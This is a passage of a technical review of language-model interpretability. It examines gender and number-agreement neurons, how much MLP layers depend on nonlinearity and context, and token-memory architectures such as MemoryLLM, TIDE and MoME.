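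You et al. tested their gender neurons by asking the models to rewrite sentences in a chosen gender. They kept the neurons for that gender active and set those for the other two to zero. If the neurons are specific to their gender, the share of words in the chosen gender should stay the same or rise, and the shares of the other two should fall.

| Model and target (larger dataset) | Masculine words | Feminine words | Neutral words |
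|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, feminine | −0.04 | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen, masculine | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Llama, feminine | −0.33 | +0.89 | −0.04 |
| Llama, masculine | +0.33 | −0.65 | −0.10 |

The changes are in the right direction, but all are below one percentage point. Some are so small that the neurons may have had almost no effect, which would score well on this test. If a model already follows the instruction to write about a woman, masking irrelevant neurons will leave the share of feminine words unchanged, and the result will count as stable. The competing methods caused much larger changes, often reducing the share of words of the requested gender.

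Small changes in word share can still matter, since adding one gendered word to a tenth of all 20-word sentences would raise the share by only 0.5 points. Both human annotators judged that more of the masked outputs had the requested gender. One annotator's figure rose from 85.4% to 99.0%, and the other's from 86.9% to 94.4%. The second annotator also judged that fewer outputs preserved the original meaning, 85.9% compared with 93.4%.

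These experiments do not separate factual gender from stereotype, because the neurons were identified using text with explicitly gendered words. A more demanding test would keep only the feminine neurons while prompting the model for a sentence about a man. If the model still wrote one without difficulty, the neurons would have little control over gender.

### "The secretaries near the cars have"

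Number agreement makes it easier to separate context from the current token. After "The secretaries near the cars", the verb should be "have", and after "The secretary near the cars", it should be "has". Both phrases end in "cars", so the model has to use the earlier noun. Arora and colleagues used pairs like this to trace number in Llama 3.1 8B. They searched for important neurons on 300 pairs for each of four sentence types and tested the resulting circuits on 40 others.

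A neuron's score depends on the difference between its activations in the two prompts:

score = [a(secretaries) − a(secretary)] × gradient

The gradient gives the neuron's effect on the logit of "have" minus the logit of "has". At the noun, the neuron's activation can differ between the prompts because the token differs. At "near" and "cars", the current token is the same in both prompts, so a nonzero score means the neuron's activation depends on context.

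The table shows some of the neurons in a circuit of 500 units. A dash means the neuron is not among the units listed at that position.

| Neuron | Text on which it activates | "secretaries" | "near" | "cars" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 17, 4140 | Plural nouns in several languages | 0.112 | 0.039 | – |
| Layer 19, 12056 | Plural subjects in English (negative activation) | 0.151 | 0.037 | 0.091 |
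| Layer 29, 10537 | Words before forms of "to be" | – | – | 0.357 |
| Layer 30, 13476 | The end of phrases like "Chen and Sandino" | – | – | 0.268 |
| Layer 30, 11158 | "It", and with negative activation, Russian nouns and pronouns | – | – | 0.516 |

The neurons in the middle layers encode whether the noun is singular or plural. Neuron 12056 is the clearest case of context dependence because it has a score at all three positions. Its activation at "cars" changes depending on whether the subject is "secretary" or "secretaries", even though "cars" is plural in both prompts. The neuron seems to track whether the subject is plural rather than whether the current word is.

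At "cars", the neurons with the highest scores are in the last few layers and help choose the verb form. Their labels fit this role, since two names joined by "and" take a plural verb and "it" takes a singular one. Arora and colleagues inferred these labels from activating examples, and some remain uncertain. For neuron 10537, they translate the Dutch word "zijn" as singular "is", but it means "are" or "to be". Projecting each neuron's output weights onto "have" and "has" would test its role more directly.

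The automatic descriptions were less helpful. The one for neuron 11158 mentions "it" and "may", and the one for 12056's negative side refers vaguely to objects or concepts. The researchers recognised the connection to grammatical number only once they had read the examples and knew what task the neurons served.

### How many neurons the verb needs

To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues set all neurons outside it to their average activations. Let m be the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verbs. They measured

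faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

where m_none is the result when every neuron has its average activation. If the full model prefers "have" by 4 logits, the fully ablated model by 0 and the circuit by 3.8, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. They also ablated the circuit itself and kept the rest of the neurons. If that left a difference of only 0.2, it would show that little of the relevant computation happens elsewhere.

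About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. The researchers count a neuron separately at each token position, so neuron 12056 can appear three times. The 200 are about 0.007% of the roughly 2.75 million neuron activations that the model computes for a six-token prompt.

The number depends on how the researchers rank the neurons. With integrated gradients, SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons did. A newer method, RelP, removed this difference. RelP calculates the gradient in a simplified version of the model that holds normalisation, attention weights and part of the MLP's gating fixed, but the final test still uses the original model.

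Gated MLPs need one more correction. If a neuron's activation is the product of two factors with values 2 and 3, multiplying each factor by its gradient gives each a score of 6. These scores add up to 12, but the activation is only 6. RelP halves the gradient at this point, so each factor scores 3 and the total matches the activation.

Arora and colleagues also found that some earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse than SAE features because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of the activations of its neurons. The output coordinates needed circuits about 100 times as large. The MLP's nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, but no comparable operation acts on each output coordinate. The researchers found similar results in two Gemma 2 models, using SAEs of different sizes for the smaller one.

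The 200 neurons are not a complete mechanism, because the attention heads worked normally in these tests. The circuit does not include whatever carries the number from "secretaries" to "cars". Replacing activations with their averages is also fairly mild, and Arora and colleagues did not try adversarial masking, which broke the six-part circuit for "her".

### German articles

German makes agreement more complicated because the definite article depends on gender and case together, and several combinations share a form.

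| Gender | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

A model could choose an article by working out the gender and case, or by associating particular contexts and nouns with particular articles. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) looked for evidence of these strategies in six models, including several versions of BERT, a German GPT-2 and a Llama model with 3.2 billion parameters.

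For a sentence with "der", they calculated how the model's weights would have to change to make "der" more likely, and how they would have to change to make "die" more likely. A small network learned to compress the gradients for such swaps into a single number h between −1 and 1, and to turn that number back into a change in the weights:

new weights = W + α × dec(h)

Here α sets the size of the change. Each network learned one swap, such as "der" to "die", the change from masculine to feminine in the nominative. Drechsel and colleagues then applied the change to the model and checked how this affected articles in other combinations of gender and case.

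The changes often affected combinations unrelated to the one used in training, and the most affected neurons overlapped substantially between swaps. In the BERT-style models, the network also tended to give the same sign to other swaps between the same two words, even when the grammatical reason for the swap was different. For example, "der" also changes to "die" when a feminine noun switches from the dative to the nominative. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations and do not follow strictly separate grammatical rules.

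The overlap is evidence against a separate set of neurons for each combination of gender and case, but it is weaker evidence against abstract rules. A model might determine gender and case in earlier layers and then use the same later neurons to produce "der" for every combination that requires it. Changing those neurons would affect both masculine nominatives and feminine datives. Next-token neurons in GPT-2 show that a model can have such a shared output step.

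The training method doesn't rule this out. It includes examples from the other combinations, for which h should be close to zero, so the network learns to recognise the chosen swap. But the training loss does not penalise the resulting weight change's side effects on other sentences.

A test of the rule would change only the model's information about the noun's gender, from masculine to feminine. If the model uses an abstract rule, "der" should become "die" in the nominative, "den" should become "die" in the accusative, and "dem" should become "der" in the dative. If it uses memorised associations, the change might work for only some nouns and cases. This is harder to test in the decoder-only models because the article usually comes before its noun, so Drechsel and colleagues had to add a classifier that could use the text on both sides of the article.

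### Are neurons the right units?

The agreement results give a practical reason to use neurons as units of analysis, since the circuits match those from SAE features in size without the reconstruction error or the need to train an SAE for each layer. Single neurons can also have large effects. For questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues found a neuron in layer 23 whose automatic description is the word "is" in text about state capitals. If that description is accurate, the neuron is the model's own version of a token-in-context feature. Changing its activation made the model name the state instead of the capital in most of their 50 examples.

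But none of these neurons is dedicated solely to plurals. Neuron 11158 activates positively on "it" and negatively on Russian nouns and pronouns, a mixture that researchers would once have taken as a clear sign of polysemanticity. Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once suggests instead that a neuron can have several uses across all the text a model sees and still have one clear use in a given sentence. The Russian examples don't matter for interpreting the neuron in an English sentence about secretaries.

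Agreement neurons also fit Cammarata's point that a neuron's contexts can look unrelated until one considers the next word. "Chen and Sandino" and "The secretaries near the cars" have little wording in common, but both require a plural verb.

The argument for learned features is that they can combine information that is spread across many neurons. Number in one short sentence involves about 200 units, many with labels that do not mention number. Drechsel and colleagues cite earlier work that found SAE features for number, gender and tense that are shared across languages. These features are closer to the concepts a linguist would use. A researcher who wants to know whether a model represents "plural" at all may find the answer faster in a dictionary of such features.

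Dunefsky and Cohan object that SAEs assume there is a true set of features to find, when later layers may depend on dense combinations of features from earlier layers. Their method instead starts from a prediction and traces back to find the direction that affects it. The direction for "she" minus "he" can draw on any number of neurons, but it is specific to the question the researcher asks.

The evidence therefore favours starting from neurons to trace how a model computes something, and using learned features or directions to describe what the neurons jointly represent. Circuits can still be large whichever unit is used. In the agreement task, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

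## Removing nonlinearity or context from whole MLP layers

To measure how much of an MLP's work consists of combining a token with its context, researchers can change a whole MLP layer and check how much worse the model predicts text. This gives a broader measure than circuits for single predictions can. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Peter Balogh replaced MLPs with linear functions of the same input. In *MemoryLLM*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) trained new models whose MLPs receive only the current token's embedding.

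| MLP | Effect of the token | Effect of context | Response to a combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Any | Any | Possible |
| Linear replacement | Linear | Linear | Impossible |
| Token embedding only | Any | None | Impossible |

The linear replacement can only add the effects of token and context. It can pass on that the token is "is" and that the passage is religious, but it cannot contain a neuron that fires only when both are true.

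### Replacing an MLP with a linear map

Balogh ran 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through each model, recorded one MLP's inputs and outputs, and calculated the linear map Wx + b that best predicted the outputs from the inputs x. Replacing the MLP with this map changed the model's perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, so a 1% rise in perplexity means the loss rose by about 0.01.

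| Model | Cheapest layer to replace | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | +0.38% | +3.7% |
| Pythia 160M | +8.6% | +117.9% |
| Pythia 410M | +3.1% | +28.6% |
| Pythia 1B | +7.4% | +31.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | +1.9% | +513.2% |

The figures for GPT-2 Medium leave out the first layer, where Balogh calls the damage catastrophic. The figures for the three smaller Pythia models cover only five or six layers of each model.

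Making a single MLP layer of GPT-2 linear therefore raises perplexity only slightly in most cases, but replacing many layers at once raises it far more than the single-layer results predict. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 raises perplexity by at most 2.5%. Twelve increases of 2.5% would compound to 34%, yet replacing twelve of these layers together raised perplexity by 246%. Either the remaining MLPs can compensate for one altered layer but not for twelve, or the errors grow as they pass through the model. The effect of replacing one layer is thus a poor guide to how much the model needs nonlinearity overall.

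Balogh also argues that some of the original MLPs were "actively harmful", because GPT-2 Medium improved after its four middle MLPs were replaced with linear maps and the rest of the model received further training on Wikipedia text. Perplexity eventually fell by 13.5%. But the same amount of further training without any replacement lowered it by 14.8%, so the training explains the improvement. A version that could mix the linear map with the original MLP lowered it by 17.3%. These results suggest that the model can do without much of the nonlinearity in those four layers, but not that the nonlinearity was harmful.

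### Predicting where the full MLP matters

An average can hide a few positions where the nonlinearity is essential. For each position, Balogh calculated

δ = L_lin − L_full

where L_lin is the loss on the next token with the linear map and L_full is the loss with the original MLP. If the linear map lowers the probability of the correct token from 50% to 32%, δ is about 0.45. A negative δ means the linear map did better.

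In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median δ was 0.003 and the 95th percentile was 0.45. The replacement hardly changes the probability of the correct token at a typical position, but it cuts that probability by more than a third at one position in twenty.

Balogh then trained a gate to choose between the linear map and the full MLP at each position. The simplest gate multiplies the input by a weight vector, adds a bias and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. If this number is above 0.5, the model uses the linear map. In the GPT-2 models, gates sent 25–56% of positions to the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1%.

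To find out what the gates rely on, Balogh trained separate gates on the whole input x, the token embedding e, and the remainder c = x − e. The table gives each gate's AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it correctly ranks a random position that needs the full MLP against a random one that does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Layer of GPT-2 Medium | Whole input | Token embedding | Remainder | "Token type" |
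|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.533 | 0.538 | 0.545 |
| 12 | 0.579 | 0.568 | 0.575 | 0.579 |
| 23 | 0.609 | 0.567 | 0.605 | 0.607 |

At layer 23, the remainder does almost as well as the whole input, and the token embedding does worse. Balogh concludes that the need for nonlinearity is "fully contextual".

### Is the need "fully contextual"?

The AUCs are too low to support such a strong conclusion. Even the best gate ranks only 61% of pairs correctly. In layer 1, the token gate's AUC is within 0.005 of the context gate's. In layer 23, the token embedding alone still beats guessing by 0.067, compared with 0.109 for the whole input. Differences of a few thousandths may also be noise, since the layer-1 gate that uses the whole input scored lower than two gates with less information.

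Balogh does not define the "token type" column, but uses the phrase elsewhere for categories such as content words and punctuation. If the column refers to those categories, a token's category alone predicts the need for nonlinearity about as well as its context does.

The remainder c also contains information about the token, because it includes the outputs of earlier MLPs. Balogh reports that e and c have a cosine similarity of about −0.35. Since c has a length of 9.7 in layer 23, its component along e is about −3.4, while e has a length of 3.1. So c, which stands for context, seems to contain roughly a negated copy of the token embedding. A linear gate could recover the token from that copy, unless most of the overlap lies along a direction that all embeddings share.

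Two features of the test may explain why every gate did poorly. First, Balogh labelled positions by whether δ was above or below the median. The median was 0.003, so a position with a δ of 0.004 got the same label as one with a δ of 0.45, although only the second matters much. Second, δ depends on the next token, which no gate receives as input. After "She moved to", a linear map might make "Paris" less likely and "London" more likely. The sign of δ would then depend on which city the writer chose, even though the current token and context were the same.

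Balogh's other test used lists of tokens that seemed to need the full MLP. In one Wikipedia sample, 221 tokens had an average δ above 0.05 in layer 12, based on at least ten occurrences each.

| New text | Listed tokens found | Still above 0.05 | Correlation with original δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other Wikipedia articles | 149 | 47 (31.5%) | 0.041 |
| LAMBADA (passages of fiction) | 100 | 22 (22.0%) | −0.062 |

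The lists clearly fail as a practical way to decide when to skip an MLP, but this is weaker evidence that the token is irrelevant. Because δ has a long tail, one position with a δ of 0.6 and nine near zero are enough to put a token on the list, and such a token will usually not qualify again in new text. The correlations also cover only tokens that Balogh had already selected for a high δ, which tends to weaken a correlation. With 100 to 149 tokens, both results are compatible with true correlations of 0.1.

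Some of Balogh's examples look more like this kind of selection effect than a complete failure to transfer. The average δ fell from 0.42 to 0.08 for "side", from 0.37 to 0.06 for "on", and from 0.37 to 0.15 for "since". All three lower values are still above the threshold of 0.05.

The safest conclusion is that token identity predicts δ poorly and that nothing else Balogh tried predicts it well. A better test of context would be whether a gate can predict which of many occurrences of a single token, such as "on", need the full MLP. Since the token would be the same each time, any success would have to come from context.

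### Other ways to measure the need

Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, measures the distance between the MLP's output and the linear map's output, which does not depend on the next token. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, one pattern of activity across eight neurons was 41 times as common at slightly nonlinear positions as at nearly linear ones. This pattern mostly picked out function words such as "a", "and" and "the", while a related pattern picked out function words in past-tense narrative. By this measure, both the token and the context seem to matter.

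The eight neurons were 79.2% accurate at predicting whether a position was in the most nonlinear quarter, but answering "no" every time would be 75% accurate. Balogh also did not find the same clear organisation of neurons in GPT-2 Medium or Large.

The choice of measure can even change whether an MLP appears to help. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) grouped positions by how many of seven frequently active neurons in that last layer were firing. The MLP raised the probability of the correct token by an average of 0.187 when none were firing and lowered it by 0.020 when all seven were, so Balogh suggested skipping the MLP when all seven fire. But in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, removing the MLP from those positions raised perplexity by 10.1%.

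Both results can be true because perplexity gives more weight to unlikely tokens. Suppose an MLP changes the probability of the correct token from 0.90 to 0.86 at one position and from 0.01 to 0.02 at another. The average probability falls from 0.455 to 0.44, but the average loss also falls, from 2.36 to 2.03.

### A first layer without context in Pythia

Pythia provides the clearest evidence that nonlinearity does more than process context. Its layers run attention and the MLP in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the token embedding. Replacing this MLP with a linear map raised perplexity by 16.9% in the 160M model, 9.5% in the 410M model, 27.1% in the 1B model and 513% in the 2.8B model. In GPT-2 Large, where the first MLP comes after attention, the same replacement raised perplexity by only 1.8%.

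*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* concludes that nonlinearity serves "context-dependent computation, not token-dependent computation", but this cannot be right for a first MLP that receives no context. That layer may instead detect particular tokens and build the kind of enlarged embedding that Gurnee and colleagues proposed for other models.

Part of the 513% may come from a poor linear fit. Every occurrence of a token gives this MLP the same input, so a sample of 10,000 tokens contains far fewer distinct inputs, perhaps only a few thousand. The 2.8B model has 2,560 input dimensions, so there is little data for each one, and the linear map could fail badly on tokens outside the sample. Fitting it to the whole vocabulary would avoid this problem.

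Later layers of the large Pythia model are more like those of GPT-2, and removing the nonlinearity from any one of layers 7 to 15 worsens performance by less than 4%. Balogh suggests that parallel layers force the MLP to do more nonlinear computation because attention has not yet processed its input. The two families also differ in how they encode position and in their training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the parallel design.

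### Models whose MLPs see only the token

Whereas Balogh altered trained models, Jaiswal and colleagues, a team at Apple, trained theirs from scratch. In MemoryLLM, each layer computes

X_(L+1) = X_L + Attn(X_L) + FFN(X_0)

Here FFN is the MLP, X_L is the residual stream that enters layer L, and X_0 contains the token embeddings. Each layer has its own MLP and normalisation step, but every MLP starts from the same token embedding.

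A neuron in a token-only MLP has the same activation on "is" regardless of the surrounding text. Context still affects the model's predictions, but only through attention. Attention can also use the MLPs' outputs from earlier positions, so a token-only MLP can influence how the model processes later words.

Because the vocabulary is finite, the MLPs can be run once for every token and replaced by a lookup table. For a model with 24 layers, 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the table holds

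128,256 × 24 × 2,048 ≈ 6.3 billion numbers

The table takes up 12.6 GB at 16 bits per number. It can stay in ordinary storage while the model fetches the rows it needs. Storing each number in 4 bits shrinks the table to 3.15 GB and raises perplexity only slightly, from 24.35 to 24.44 on a Wikipedia test set.

The next table compares MemoryLLM with ordinary models after training on 50 billion tokens. "Active" parameters exclude those that the lookup table replaces.

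| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 265M | 265M | 23.19 | 32.22 |
| MemoryLLM | 737M | 245M | 22.08 | 29.98 |
| Ordinary | 737M | 737M | 19.73 | 25.49 |
| MemoryLLM | 1,208M | 402M | 20.93 | 27.26 |

With 737 million total parameters, MemoryLLM has 12% higher perplexity than an ordinary model of the same size on web text and 18% higher on Wikipedia. Even the version with 1.2 billion parameters does worse than the ordinary 737M model. MemoryLLM compares better by active parameters, where a version with 245 million beats an ordinary model with 265 million, but that version had almost three times as many parameters as the ordinary model during training.

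Jaiswal and colleagues also compared the designs at about 250 million and 1 billion total parameters. At about 1 billion parameters, they again found a notable gap after training both models on 150 billion tokens. The gap narrowed across the sizes they tested as training data increased from 25 to 150 billion tokens.

### Which tasks depend on the token-only MLPs

Jaiswal and colleagues tested what the token-only MLPs contribute by multiplying the MLPs' outputs by a factor α and gradually reducing α. The table gives accuracy for the billion-parameter MemoryLLM.

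| Task | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: predict the last word of a passage | 36.1% | 10.9% |
| ARC-Easy: science questions | 51.6% | 31.7% |
| HellaSwag: choose a plausible continuation | 37.2% | 33.0% |
| PIQA: everyday physical reasoning | 70.2% | 68.0% |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | 62.1% | 61.3% |
| WinoGrande: work out what a word refers to | 52.3% | 50.1% |

They conclude that these MLPs matter more for recalling facts than for reasoning. The fall on ARC-Easy and the small change on PIQA fit this view. WinoGrande is less informative because the model already scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. BoolQ has a similar problem, since always answering "yes" scores about 62%.

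LAMBADA consists of passages chosen because their last word is hard to predict without the broader context, so it does not fit well in the recall group, where Jaiswal and colleagues put it. Its large drop suggests that token-only MLPs also support predictions that depend on context, presumably because attention uses the information these MLPs add to earlier words.

This experiment cannot show which abilities a model loses when its MLPs have no access to context, because it reduces the contribution of MLPs that already lack that access. Finding out would require comparing MemoryLLM with an ordinary model of the same size on each task.

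### Restoring part of the context

Flex-MemoryLLM makes part of the MLP depend on context again. An ordinary MLP in these models has about 8h² parameters, where h is the number of dimensions in the residual stream. Flex-MemoryLLM moves h², 2h² or 3h² of them into a module that takes the current residual stream as input, while the output of the rest still depends only on the token.

With 3h² contextual MLP parameters, three-eighths of the usual number, the billion-parameter model closely matched the perplexity of an ordinary model of the same total size. It also outperformed the ordinary 737M model, despite having only 704 million active parameters. Contextual MLPs therefore seem to provide most of their benefit with well under half their usual parameters.

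Jaiswal and colleagues describe the contextual module as linear. If it is, the MLP sublayer adds a nonlinear function of the token to a linear function of the residual stream, and cannot detect combinations of the two. But performance improved as the module grew to 3h² parameters, even though a linear map from h dimensions to h dimensions needs only h² and could not compute anything new with more. Either the extra parameters make training easier or the larger module is not purely linear. Until it is clear which, the result does not show that a model can do without token–context combinations in its MLPs.

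*STEM* (2026) offers evidence that such combinations are useful. A common gated MLP computes

y = W_down [SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x]

where SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Replacing W_up x with a stored vector for the current token improved performance on a range of tasks. Replacing W_gate x with a stored vector made performance worse. The successful version keeps a factor that can depend on context, so the MLP can still respond to combinations.

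*STAPLE* (2026) adds a token vector to W_up x instead of replacing W_up x, so the method suits models that have already been trained. In a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, using these vectors in 12 layers instead of 4 raised the average test score only from 45.10 to 45.59.

### Adding token identity to every layer

The Apple team's next design leaves the ordinary MLPs in place. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, argue that a standard model looks up each token once, at the input, and can then lose track of which token it was. Their models add a token memory m to the output of every layer:

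h_new = h + FFN(h) + m, where m = Σ_k α_k M_k(t)

Here h is the residual stream after attention, leaving out normalisation, and M_k(t) is the vector for token t in table k. The weights α_k depend on h, so context controls how much each table contributes. One extra table contains only zeros, which lets the model ignore the memory.

The argument for this design starts from pairs such as "1847" and "1851", which occur in similar contexts and can end up with similar vectors. An MLP is a continuous function, so similar inputs limit how different its outputs can be. Suppose two inputs are a distance d apart and the MLP can magnify distances by at most a factor of K. If the ideal outputs are a distance D apart, the error on at least one of the tokens must be at least

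(D − Kd) / 2

With D = 10, K = 4 and d = 1, the minimum error is 3. A lookup table has no such limit, because it can store any vector for each token. The bound does not prove that real MLPs have this problem, since that depends on the sizes of D and K.

| Size | Average test score, ordinary model | With 8 token tables |
|---|---|---|
| 750M | 59.7 | 60.7 |
| 1B | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| 3B | 67.2 | 68.3 |

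With 24 tables, the 1B model scored 63.7. Loss improved most for rare tokens. With 8 tables, it fell by 0.704 for the rarest tenth of the vocabulary and by 0.068 for the most common tenth. In the last layer, the table of zeros received 53% of the weight for the rarest tokens and 89% for the most common ones, so the model made little use of the memory for common tokens.

Size is an important confound. According to Jaiswal and colleagues' storage figures, 24 tables hold about 6.3 billion parameters, several times as many as the original 1B model. The model uses few of them for any one token, so computation increases little, but the comparison does not show that token memory is a better use of extra parameters than other methods. It also provides little evidence about whether contextual MLPs are necessary, because TIDE keeps them all.

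The large model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash already uses a token-indexed memory, Engram, in two of its layers. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduced Engram, which looks up short sequences of tokens instead of single ones so that early layers don't have to assemble familiar phrases such as "Diana, Princess of Wales". The lookup depends only on the tokens, but a gate that reads the residual stream can suppress the result when it does not fit the context (*Let the Gate Decide*, 2026).

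### Letting context choose the memory

A single vector for "python" has to represent both the programming language and the snake. *MoME* (Li, Sigal and Liao, 2026) instead gives each token a row of several vectors in a table, and uses the context in the residual stream to select and weight them. The result is a learned version of a token-in-context feature, but it lies outside the MLP, because MoME adds it to the values that attention heads pass between positions.

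Li and colleagues compared this with simpler kinds of memory in a model with 135 million parameters, not counting the memory. All three memories in the table had 151 million parameters. Loss is in bits per byte of text, and lower is better. The CORE score averages accuracy on 22 tasks after adjusting for guessing.

| Memory | Loss | CORE score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8785 | 0.145 |
| One set of vectors per token | 0.8633 | 0.152 |
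| Vectors for pairs of tokens | 0.8636 | 0.153 |
| MoME | 0.8621 | 0.157 |

Memory that depends only on the token lowered the loss by 0.0152. Making the memory depend on context as well lowered it by a further 0.0012, so most of the improvement did not require context. A larger test used 780 million parameters outside the memory and 100 billion training tokens, with only one training run for each design. The token-only memory had a slightly lower loss on text like the training data (0.6463, against 0.6504 for MoME). MoME had slightly lower losses on three other kinds of text and a higher CORE score (0.369, against 0.348).

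Li and colleagues also tested whether MoME's choices of memory vectors vary with word meaning, using 670 pairs of sentences that share a word in either the same sense or different senses. At 117 of the 144 places where the model chooses memory vectors, the choices differed more between sentences that used the word in different senses than between those that used it in the same sense. This may reflect the topic of the sentence rather than the sense of the word, since the two often change together. Li and colleagues acknowledge that only an intervention could show whether these choices improve the model's answers.

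In *Memory Attention* (Kang, 2026), each attention value is the sum of a stored token vector and a key computed from the context. This design also improved language modelling, though it used additional memory parameters.

### Why these models do not explain ordinary MLPs

A model trained without contextual MLPs can learn to compensate with its other components. For example, an ordinary model might use an MLP neuron to detect "is" in religious text. MemoryLLM cannot have that neuron, but its attention heads could learn to promote the same next words. The two models might then predict this text equally well, even though the ordinary model uses the neuron. The 12% gap in perplexity therefore measures how well training can make up for the restriction, not how much an ordinary model relies on context in its MLPs.

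When Jaiswal and colleagues removed one MLP at a time, the first few layers mattered most in MemoryLLM, while in an ordinary model the early and late layers both mattered more than the middle ones. Scaling down all the MLPs damaged the ordinary model more than MemoryLLM. In the ordinary model, later MLPs depend on the outputs of earlier ones.

For the same reason, patterns inside MemoryLLM's MLPs are not evidence about MLPs in other models. Jaiswal and colleagues found that MemoryLLM's MLPs treat similar tokens alike, with clusters for personal names, places and punctuation. An MLP that receives only token embeddings can hardly organise its activity except by token. In an ordinary model, MLP neurons might respond to the topic of a passage or to whether a distant noun is singular or plural.

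A more direct test would combine the two approaches in a model that has already been trained. A researcher could replace one of its MLPs with

f(t) + Wx + b

where f(t) is a stored vector for the current token and Wx + b is a linear function of the full input. Any improvement over Balogh's linear map would show how much of the nonlinearity depends on the token alone. In the first layer of Pythia, the replacement could reproduce the MLP exactly. In other layers, the remaining loss would come from nonlinear effects that involve context, including responses to particular combinations of token and context.
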